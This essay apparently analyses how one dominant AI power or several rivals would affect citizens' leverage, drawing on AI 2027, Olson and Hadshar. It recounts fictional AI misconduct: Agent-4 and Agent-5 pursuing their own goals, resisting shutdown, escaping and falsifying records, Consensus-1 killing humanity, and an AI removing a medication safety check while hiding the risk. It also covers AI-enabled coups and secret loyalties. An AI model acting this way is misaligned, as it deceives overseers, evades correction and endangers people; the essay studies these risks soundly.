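# One dominant AI power or several rivals: what each would mean for citizens' leverage

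## What do "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean, and what leverage could citizens lose?

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence often classify scenarios by how many power holders remain. A power holder is a company, state, faction or AI system that can impose its decisions on others. In a unipolar scenario, one power holder can prevail over all the others combined. In a multipolar scenario, several remain and none can overrule the rest. Citizens' leverage is whatever they can withhold or do to make power holders listen to them: work, taxes, military service, obedience, votes, departure, revolt. Rulers and owners listen to ordinary people partly because they need them. AI could weaken this leverage because it may come to do most of the work that people do now, including much of the fighting and policing. The number of power holders matters for how much leverage citizens keep, but it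 is not obvious whether they would keep more under one AI power or several.

### Strict and loose senses of "unipolar"

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence or supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition doesn't specify who rules. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enough people adopted and enforced. It may contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, and its inhabitants may elect the people who run it. Citizens of a unipolar world could therefore have a good deal of leverage or none.

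A singleton has no independent societies outside it. Bostrom observed that when one state among many goes bad, better-run states may overtake it, neighbors may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and flourishing societies elsewhere may give its reformers a model. A bad singleton would lack these protections, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders.

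A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which someone could create a singleton. The term comes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014). An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that the standard is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the winner might have to be safe from every present and future counterattack. Either the advantage or the singleton can exist without the other, since states could form a singleton by treaty with nobody far ahead, and the holder of a decisive lead could decline to use it. Most AI stories connect the two through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and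 progress becomes very fast (the premise of scenarios such as *AI 2027*). One developer pulls ahead and then stops the others from catching up.

"Multipolar" tends to mean any scenario that isn't unipolar. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition covers both a standoff between two armed superpowers and a market of ten thousand companies.

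Scholars of international relations use "unipolar" in a weaker sense. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) defines a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of resources and excels in every component of state capability: population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength, and organizational competence. A system is unipolar when only one state qualifies. The United States did, with roughly a quarter of world output and 46 percent of world military spending in 2006. Unipolarity in this sense describes the distribution of resources, which Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish from influence, hegemony and empire.

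In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro defines a unipolar system partly by the limits of the leader's power. Other states have room to follow their own policies, especially on matters they care about more than the leader does, and some can deter the leader outright. He listed eight that could, all nuclear powers: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. A state that could control the external behavior of all the others would be a hegemon, and Monteiro's theory would no longer apply.

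A political scientist would call the world of 1995 unipolar, but it was multipolar by the standard of most AI scenarios. Human civilization has always been multipolar as Bales (2025) uses the term in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, because even after the Cold War other nations and corporations could check the American government. He reserves extreme unipolarity for an actor that could behave with impunity even if the rest of the world united against it. This strict sense is the relevant one for citizens, because it describes the case in which no outside power could check the dominant actor.

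### The count depends on the level

Nobody can count power holders without first deciding what to count. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems. They ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, and their simplest model reduces the question to three lengths of time. The first powerful AI system needs an attack time, *AT*, to prepare a strike that would permanently disempower the others. The next system starts later by a lag, *LT*, and needs a defense time, *DT*, to protect itself. The outcome is unipolar when

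*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

If the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defense 3, the defender is typically ready at 18, before the attack at 30. With the model's assumed spread around those averages, the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3 percent. If the lag instead averages 60 and the attack 6, a single winner is almost certain. All the contestants in this model are machines. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one, because some might share human values and people might matter in a coalition. They also warn that a long conflict among the machines could harm humans. Neither point concerns what citizens can demand of a government.

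Three companies lead the sale of AI models, one dominates the sale of AI chips, and one dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a combined share of 88 percent for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. If we count countries instead of companies, all three model companies fall under one government.

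Governments are seldom a single actor. Heads of state have had to rely on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could remove them, and chief executives have needed the support of their boards and senior managers. Stead and Hobbs point out that a leader with loyal AI systems could act without such a coalition. A state that had always had several power holders would then have only one, even though the number of states had not changed.

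Two rival states, East and West, could each have a nuclear deterrent and their own advanced AI. In each state, a single faction could rule through AI systems that run the army, the police and the ministries on its orders. This world would be multipolar because neither state could overrule the other, but each country would be unipolar at home because its ruling faction could prevail over everyone else there combined.

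| What one counts | Number | What a citizen of East could still use |
|---|---|---|
| States | Two | Departure, if East lets people out and West lets them in; the example of West, if life there is better |
| Factions ruling East | One | No rival party, general or ministry to side with |
| AI companies in East | Perhaps several | A choice of supplier, though every supplier obeys the faction |
| AI systems | One design or many; both factions might run copies of the same model | Nothing, unless some system takes instructions from citizens |

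This world is multipolar, but we can infer very little from that about whether anyone has to listen to a resident of East. If East's faction split and each half needed allies, that resident would gain leverage even though there would still be two states. A democratic world republic would be unipolar, but parties would compete for votes within it, and its citizens might well be better placed than those of East or West. However, they would depend entirely on the republic's own rules because they would have nowhere else to go.

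### What citizens can withhold

Elites have often given up some power without losing a revolution. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on why and finds three kinds of reason: economic growth that narrowed inequality made redistribution less frightening to the rich, wars required willing soldiers and new taxes, and industry required educated workers. Stead and Hobbs, discussing human redundancy, give a similar list for the present: people have kept a stake in the structures they live under because employers wanted their work, sellers wanted their business, armies wanted recruits, and governments could not run without their cooperation.

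AI directly affects most of these, and work is the clearest example. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that a strike has force because it stops output, so the threat is weak if withdrawing human labor barely reduces national production. A general strike that halts four-fifths of an economy is an emergency for any government, but a government can wait out a strike if machines keep nine-tenths of the economy running. Buying power would fall too as machines replaced workers, because most people's spending comes from their wages. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists consumer choice and strikes among people's checks on companies, and adds that AI-enabled platforms already rearrange labor markets faster than workers can organize a response.

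Citizens' work gives them leverage through the taxes it generates. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, argues that governments which raise most of their revenue from AI capital will lose their incentive to attend to citizens' needs, as states that depend on oil rents often have. This argument is only about incentives, so a government could still look after people for other reasons.

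Soldiers and police have leverage because they can refuse orders, and sometimes do when told to fire on a crowd. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* calls military control the most speculative of its concerns, because autonomous forces still need maintenance, supply chains and organization. But a ruler only has to replace enough people that the loyalty of the rest is easy to buy or check. Surveillance helps a ruler check their loyalty and makes it riskier for everyone else to organize disobedience. According to an index the essay cites, 75 of 176 countries were already using AI surveillance by 2019.

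Revolt probably gave citizens less leverage to begin with than people assume. Von Knebel finds little correlation between heavily armed populations and democracy, and doubts that fear of overthrow was the main cause of the rise of modern democracy. Some scholars reply that even an uprising that can't win gives citizens leverage if the government would lose a lot by putting it down. Machines that could put it down with little loss to the government would weaken that argument too.

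The ability to leave is the source of leverage most closely tied to polarity, since citizens need another power holder to move to. AI also erodes this leverage by reducing a ruler's need for citizens' labor and taxes. Emigrants hurt a ruler by taking both with them, but a ruler who needs neither may welcome their departure.

A ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and a judge can rule against a ministry staffed by software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that voting keeps a government's goals in line with the people's because a government that strays will be voted out. But those in office can also narrow the people's options, for instance by restricting speech, and better access to AI would help them do it. Enforcement is a deeper problem, because an election removes a president through the officials, police and soldiers who act on the result. Where AI systems have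 replaced those people, the result takes effect only if the systems follow the law instead of the incumbent.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* hypothesizes that parties, civil society and the rule of law depend on material conditions, above all on how many people a state needs. It acknowledges that no single accepted theory explains what caused democracy. It seems right that these institutions could weaken if states needed fewer people, but how soon is much less certain. No democracy has yet stopped needing most of its people's labor, and institutions also consist of laws, habits and expectations, which can outlast the conditions that produced them, perhaps long enough for people to write new rules for AI.

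### Who gains, and two claims about rivalry

Leverage that citizens lose could pass to human elites such as owners, executives and faction leaders, to states as institutions, or to AI systems. *The Digital Gorilla* counts AI as a separate holder of power alongside the people, the state and enterprises. Bales describes three ways this might end. Extreme power concentration would leave totalitarian states, monopolistic corporations or a handful of nations in charge. In systemic control loss, people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that the interaction of those systems, rather than any human, steers society. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, seize control. The difference matters to citizens because a president or an owner may want popularity or fear a popular rival, while an automated process that maximizes output has no such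 motive unless somebody builds one in.

Citizens could also lose leverage without suffering harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI capability is automatically safe. It also argues that anyone who predicts that concentration will permanently disempower people must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

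Two opposing claims try to explain how rivalry would affect citizens' leverage. The courting claim is that rivalry protects citizens because rivals need popular support and will offer people money, rights, services or a say to win it. The delegation claim is that rivalry takes influence away from citizens because rivals who fear falling behind hurry to hand work and decisions to AI.

Von Knebel's example of soldiers and taxpayers gives the courting claim some historical support, at least for times when rulers needed large numbers of people. For the delegation claim, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of companies that would prefer to keep their human employees but replace them because more automated competitors would otherwise beat them. Bales extends this reasoning to any powerful group, arguing that groups that fail to delegate lose to those that do.

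Both claims can be true at once. A government in an AI race might delegate its ministries' work to AI to keep pace with a foreign rival, and in the same year court its own voters by sending every household a monthly payment. The households would be better off that year, but whether the payments continued would depend on whether the government still had to win elections after automating.

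## What happens to citizens when one AI leader wins?

Stories in which one company or state wins the AI race usually start with several competitors, one of which then pulls ahead through an intelligence explosion. The best-known version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, and their governments. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people at most work, though they thought a later date quite possible. An update moved their date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The argument for a single winner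 depends less on the date than on how fast progress becomes once AI does the research.

### Why a short lead might be decisive

*AI 2027* measures this speed with a multiplier, the number of months of ordinary algorithmic research a company completes in one month with AI's help. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027, 25 in August and about 50 in September. DeepCent is about two months behind by then. A two-month lead equals three months of ordinary research at a multiplier of 1.5, but between four and eight years at 25 to 50. American officials in the story worry that a six-month lead in hacking ability could leave an opponent defenseless.

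Whether such a lead would last is less certain. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that competitors may have their own intelligence explosions within months. The leader would then keep its advantage only if those competitors started far enough behind or its own first jump was big enough. Progress could also reach its limits, which would let competitors catch up. If ordinary research would take ten years to reach those limits, research a hundred times faster would take 36.5 days, and a competitor two months behind would reach them soon afterwards.

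A leader might instead win by growing faster than everyone else. Hadshar calls this outgrowing the world and considers it possible but speculative. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its economy every year, roughly the pace *AI 2027* imagines for an economy run by robots. If everyone else's output doubles every twenty years, the leader passes 99 percent of world output in under nine years. The leader would have to keep its technology to itself throughout, and trade, theft and imitation make that hard.

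Governments can also reduce the number of competitors, with or without an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, China merges its leading researchers into a group led by DeepCent. The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to hand the data centers of trailing American companies to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, against DeepCent's 10. All this requires is a government that believes a foreign rival is close. (A retelling of the story keeps three companies in contention.)

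The team that described this outcome doesn't recommend it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, with multiple companies in multiple countries developing AI slowly. In the team's follow-up scenario, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, the technology's power is spread widely over a decade before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

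### The public in *AI 2027*

For most of 2027, Americans in the story dislike AI but don't know how advanced it has become. OpenBrain keeps its best systems secret from almost everyone except its leaders, a small research group and a few dozen officials. Ten thousand people protested in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of the company and 25 percent approve. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, then goes back to racing China.

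In the fictional scenario AI 2027, a whistleblower gives the press a memo in October warning that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress sends subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The government also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. The protest worked even though most of those employees had stopped contributing usefully to the research by June, so a strike would barely have slowed it. People may keep some influence for a while after their work is no longer needed.

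The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of two people's votes. Public pressure contributes to the decision to slow down, but the same public fails to persuade the same committee in the race ending.

In *AI 2027*, after the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals instead of OpenBrain's. China offers major concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favor negotiating, but the President refuses because the United States is ahead. Agent-5 becomes a brilliant adviser to senior officials, who accept more and more of its suggestions. At the end of 2027 humans could probably still switch it off, so it avoids open conflict and gains power through persuasion and favors. *AI 2027* says December 2027 was probably the last month in which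 people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

In the race ending of AI 2027, most people lose their jobs. In 2028 politicians who take Agent-5's advice are unusually generous to displaced workers, and people are happy to be replaced. The American and Chinese AI systems, both misaligned, later negotiate a peace that replaces them with a single system, Consensus-1, which serves neither country. Citizens receive a luxurious basic income, but the political institutions they might have used to resist are already captured. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion. Living standards rise for two years while citizens lose their leverage, so in this scenario their comfort is poor evidence that anyone still has to listen to them.

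In the slowdown ending, researchers shut down Agent-4 and build AI systems that do follow human orders. The President merges the top five trailing American projects into OpenBrain. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and its formal orders outrank those of any individual leader.

Citizens still vote in November 2028, and the election has some effect. All the candidates support a safety net for people who lose their jobs. The committee could give one candidate the best campaign adviser in the world, but it gives both major parties the same access. Some members do this on principle, and others because they fear that a colleague would talk to the press and that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly. But voters have little say over AI. The President, after consulting the committee, chooses to race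 China for military dominance. The AI system released to the public has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. When voters at town halls ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President answers vaguely about experts. His opponent, who wants Congress to control them, loses the election.

By 2029 the government is on course to raise almost all its revenue from AI companies, and many people live on a basic income. Chinese citizens gain free elections in 2030, when AI systems sabotage the state's attempt to suppress protests. The systems had planned the sabotage for years with their American counterparts. The protesters had little leverage of their own, and the world government that follows is obviously under American control.

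An appendix treats it as plausible either way whether the committee would ever give up its power. A united committee could use AI systems throughout the government, industry and the military to defeat Congress. If its members disagreed, the systems would not serve one side alone, and Congress could have real influence. The authors expect that most of this struggle would have happened in 2028, out of public view. Citizens' future would then depend on whether ten to twenty people disagreed with each other, and on whether the losing side asked the public for help.

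### Apex AI and Project Fortress

In Hadshar's story, a fictional American company called Apex AI builds systems in 2029 that do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, some of them in China, follow within months. Fearing that China will overtake the US, the American government merges all the country's AI development into a classified program, Project Fortress, under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. The story involves no misaligned AI and no coup.

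Three seats are not a majority, but the council depends on Apex for much of its information. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the council makes the main decisions about military AI and the redistribution of income. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI. The merged company would control 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The proposal fails after the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States and cause the economy to collapse. Citizens could still have objected, but when they ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, the advisers, mostly weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, argue that it serves the national interest.

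By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated. Apex and Paradox executives could seize the council but don't need to, because their systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news. Fear of China justified the merger of the AI projects and then protected the companies from the president. Once China has fallen far behind, the public has no independent source of information to help it reconsider those decisions.

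The story leaves open what elections would be about. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar suggested that American elections could continue, with parties using biased AI systems to select candidates. Candidates would compete by offering handouts, and the most generous would win, while a small group decided foreign policy, investment and even which views people come to hold. Voters could still get handouts, since candidates would need their votes, but they would have no say in the decisions that determine whether the handouts continue.

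### Coups without soldiers

A ruler who wants to end elections has always needed the help of staff and soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need, because systems loyal to a few people could replace anyone who might refuse, resign or tell others. *AI-enabled power grabs*, an 80,000 Hours summary based largely on that paper, lists mutiny among the checks that would disappear.

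A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance is about 90 percent.

A few people could gain that loyalty in several ways. A head of state could have military systems trained to obey the office instead of the law. A company's leaders could give their systems a secret loyalty, which the systems would pass on when they helped build the next generation. A chief executive with the formal right to command today's AI could order it to make its successors personally obedient. An attacker with a large advantage in hacking could take over or disable another country's military systems. The plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to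 seize power when they persuaded other forces to stay out of it.

This argument has limits. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies made up mostly of people can still refuse to take part. Research by Anthropic has shown that developers can train hidden behavior into a model and that this behavior can survive safety training. That makes secret loyalties more plausible, but planning and carrying out a coup undetected would be far harder. Copies of a model also share their flaws, so a plotter could make every copy loyal at once, but an inspector who found the loyalty in one copy would have reason to distrust them all.

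The same technical ability could protect citizens. If developers can make an AI system loyal to a person, they can very likely make it obey the law, and *AI 2027* suggests training military systems to refuse to help with coups. In its slowdown ending, every committee member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so no member can secretly use it against the others. But this protects the public only if some members want to protect it.

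### The case for one leader

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer a single winner. Hadshar grants that a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety. War between great powers would end if one country held all the power, and fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons. *AI 2027* gives some support to the point about competition, since people in charge cite DeepCent's progress when they want to keep using Agent-4, trust Agent-5 or put AI in charge of weapons. A leader without rivals could delay such decisions. Becoming the only leader might still be dangerous, because everyone else has reason to take risks to prevent it.

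In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why a lone ruler might treat subjects well. Roving bandits rob a place and move on, so they have no reason to leave anything behind. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and takes a regular share as tax, earns more when his subjects produce more, so he limits his theft, keeps other bandits away and pays for things that make people productive. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, whose subjects preferred him to the roving bandits he defeated.

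Suppose that subjects would produce 200 units a year if nobody taxed them, and that they work less as the tax rate *t* rises, so that

output = 200 × (1 − *t*).

At a tax of 90 percent, the subjects produce 20 and the ruler collects 18. At 50 percent, they produce 100 and the ruler collects 50, the most the ruler can get. If schools and clinics would cost the ruler 10 and raise output by 30 percent, output would rise to 130 and the ruler's half to 65, a gain of 15 for a cost of 10. Even a purely self-interested ruler would build them, and the subjects would keep 65 instead of 50.

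The ruler's security in power also matters. If the ruler pays the 10 this year and collects the extra 15 next year, the investment is worthwhile only if the ruler has more than a two-thirds chance of still being in power. A leader with no rivals can expect to stay in power, so Olson's logic seems to favor a secure AI leader over an insecure one.

But AI changes where the ruler's income comes from. Suppose the ruler owns machines that produce 1,000 units, and people's output falls to a tenth of its former level because few employers need their labor.

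| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects' output at a 50 percent tax | 100 | 10 |
| Ruler's tax income | 50 | 5 |
| Ruler's income from machines | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cost of schools and clinics | 10 | 10 |
| Extra tax they bring in | 15 | 1.5 |
| Ruler's net gain from providing them | 5 | −8.5 |

The ruler is twenty times richer and could pay for the schools and clinics with 1 percent of its income, but it no longer profits from doing so. It also has almost no financial reason to limit taxes. Raising the tax to 90 percent used to reduce its income by 32 units out of 50, and now reduces it by 3.2 out of 1,005.

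The incentive fails well before people stop working. With these numbers, the schools and clinics stop paying for themselves once subjects' output falls below about 67, a loss of a third. Cheaper services could delay this. If AI cut their cost from 10 to 1, they would be profitable again even at an output of 10. But once subjects produce nothing, services lose money at any cost above zero, and people become a cost if they occupy land or use energy that machines could use. Consensus-1 reaches that point in 2030.

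### Goodwill without enforcement

Citizens might still do well if the ruler cared about them even slightly. Supporting them would cost a government with a fully automated economy very little, and Hadshar acknowledges that great wealth could leave most people materially well off. A ruler certain of keeping power would also have less reason to censor critics or torture opponents. This argument for a single AI leader is more promising than Olson's because it doesn't require the public to be useful to the ruler.

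A good outcome would depend on the ruler's goodwill lasting, and citizens would have no way to ensure that. Hadshar argues that even well-meaning rulers would be tempted to break their promises when other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no consequences. No strike, uprising or foreign rival could force a single global ruler to keep its word. Olson saw part of this problem in ordinary autocracies, where subjects can't fully rely on an autocrat's promise because no court or other independent power can enforce it.

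AI might make promises more binding, but someone still needs the power to demand them. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems enforce their bargain by building a new system to carry it out. Each is powerful enough to make the other agree to terms. Citizens have nothing comparable to offer or withhold, so they get whatever the AI systems, or the people who control them, want to give them.

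Goodwill becomes even less reliable over time. A kind ruler may change their mind, die or lose an internal struggle, and any successor would inherit the same loyal army and have just as little need for tax revenue. The ruler could have AI systems preserve their values permanently, but a cruel ruler could do the same, and even a kind one would make their own mistakes permanent. Laws that AI systems enforced against the ruler as well as the public would be safer, but a ruler who already controlled those systems would have to agree to give up the power to overrule everyone else.

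## What changes when several AI leaders remain?

A ruler who controlled the only advanced AI would have little reason to share power, but some writers doubt that anyone will get that far ahead. They expect progress to be slower than in *AI 2027*, or competitors to stay close enough to copy the leader, so several power holders would remain for years.

### Why the leader might not pull away

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is a story of this kind. By 2028 Anthropic has AI systems that far surpass people at coding, mathematics and much of AI research, yet no intelligence explosion follows. Research still needs experiments that use large numbers of chips, and the systems aren't vastly better than people at judging which experiments are worth running.

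Suppose a research project takes ten months, half of it spent thinking and writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. AI that thinks and codes a hundred times faster would complete the project in just over five months, only about twice as fast. In *AI 2027*, research runs 50 times faster by September 2027, so the AI systems must learn far more from each experiment. One commenter on Laine's story agreed that experiments would slow research down, but still expected superintelligence within a year of the point Laine's characters reach in 2027 or 2028. Disagreement about how much experiments slow research explains much of the difference between stories with one leader and stories with several.

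Robots are a further obstacle in Laine's story. Brilliant AI engineers can't conjure up factories, and robots learn to move from real-world data that takes time to collect. Metal, energy, land and permits also run short. Robot production roughly quadruples each year in the early 2030s. At that rate, a country one year behind has a quarter as many robots as the leader, a serious disadvantage but perhaps not enough for the leader to conquer a nuclear power. (Laine does give the United States a working missile defense by 2034, which makes China's survival as an equal harder to explain.)

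Competitors can also keep up by copying. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough chips can run it. In Laine's story, these published models stay within a year of the best private ones through 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the team behind *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent starts 2027 more than six months behind and catches up partly by using a stolen American model.

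The AI Futures Project added competitors for a simpler reason. At the start of 2026, several American companies were close to the lead, and there was no sign that any of them was about to pull far ahead.

### How far apart the leaders are in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American companies at the frontier with the dozens in China that build competitive models. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released one that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. If one or two Chinese developers fail, China still has others near the front.

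Chinese developers are several months behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. For published models from any country, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026.

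The gap looks smaller when measured in test scores. Stanford HAI judged in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost completely closed. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives the figure as 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

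A gap of a few percent can also be a gap of several months. On Epoch AI's index, published models lagged by four months, or 8 points. That is roughly 5 percent of the score of a leading American model from December 2025, which was about 152 points.

The gap also depends on the skill. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as all but erased. But hacking matters more than front-end coding to who could overpower whom. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier systems, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

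The trend may not continue. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A developer that relies on copying can stay seven months behind for years without being able to take the lead. If the Americans slowed down, such a developer would catch up more slowly than its past progress suggests, and if they stopped the copying, it might no longer be able to compete.

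Seven months matters more the faster research moves. At the pace *AI 2027* describes for September 2027, seven months of research would equal 29 years of ordinary work. The figures for late 2026 fit a future with several leaders, but they don't rule out a single winner if research suddenly speeds up.

### Three American companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's scenario comes closest to a controlled comparison between one leader and several. It keeps the dates and very fast progress of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. If nothing else had changed, the competitors would explain any difference in the ending.

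Several other things did change. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the misaligned system Agent-4 accepts being shut down, while here it resists and escapes. The author, named only as Steven, also made AI somewhat easier to align, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more influential. Easier alignment and a better government would help people even if OpenBrain had no competitors, so competition can explain only part of why this story turns out better for humanity than *AI 2027*'s race ending.

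Steven says the main effects of having several companies close together are a more intense race, earlier public release of powerful systems, and a wider variety of AI systems.

The race mostly works against safety. Elaris at first refuses to let its AI reason in a form that people can't read, because its researchers find that this makes misbehavior harder to catch. It falls further behind OpenBrain despite having more computing power, and within months it adopts unreadable reasoning too. NeuroMorph's research on the inner workings of models helps Elaris do this without bringing back the bad behavior, but a company without that luck would have made the same choice under the same pressure.

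By summer 2027 OpenBrain, the leader, devotes 3 percent of its computing power to safety, compared with 7 percent at Elaris and 9 percent at NeuroMorph, up from 4. But OpenBrain also devotes 3 percent in *AI 2027*, so Steven gave the race little weight in working out how the stories would diverge. Because OpenBrain's share was already low and stayed the same, we can't use the comparison to measure how much competition reduces the share devoted to safety.

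The share rises to 20 percent in November, after NeuroMorph has merged into Elaris and the President has forced OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the merged company. The United States has just fallen behind China, which would normally be an argument for spending less on safety. The increase is possible because the government is willing to accept some delay and American companies no longer compete with each other.

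### What early release does for the public

Companies with close competitors need customers and investors, so they release powerful systems sooner. In May and June 2027, some executives want more time to fix problems, but others argue that the company can't keep expanding without the revenue, and they win. The new systems can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers, and unemployment jumps.

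Then a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medication. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that the system had identified the overdose risk and didn't report it. People protest in several states. Congress requires AI companies to hand over their most advanced models for national security testing and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

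In the newer story, Americans have already spent months losing jobs to AI and reading about its failures when a whistleblower exposes Agent-4 in October. The President orders Agent-4 shut down. In the more secretive world of *AI 2027*, the decision after a similar leak rests on a narrow committee vote. Citizens in the newer story have leverage through protest and the prospect of elections, and they can use it in time because competition has let them see what AI can do.

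That depends on politicians responding to a fairly small disaster. One commenter on the scenario thought four hospital deaths would be in the news for a day, and guessed that it would take around 10,000 deaths to change policy. Even then, the commenter expected politicians to choose the wrong policy. The effect is also temporary. People learn about the systems that companies sell, and a company that no longer needed customers to fund its research could go back to secrecy.

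### More kinds of AI, good and bad

Having more companies raises both the chance that at least one builds an aligned system and the chance that at least one builds a misaligned one. Suppose each company independently has a 30 percent chance of building an aligned system. With three companies, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one succeeds and a 97 percent chance that at least one fails. In practice the companies use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the benefit of having three.

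The outcome then depends on whether the aligned systems can hold off the misaligned ones. Steven sees advantages on both sides. An aligned system can tell the truth about itself, and people who recognize it as aligned will give it chips and support. A misaligned system can break laws and act without permission, and it can exploit any field where attack is easier than defense. Steven leaves the net effect on humanity open, but he admits he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is part of why Elaris succeeds.

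A second AI system also gives the government a second opinion. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to test each other, and over a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. They still conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, which is enough for the President. With only OpenBrain's systems, the government would have had to rely on Agent-4 or related systems. The public sees a redacted version of the report.

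### Who gets courted

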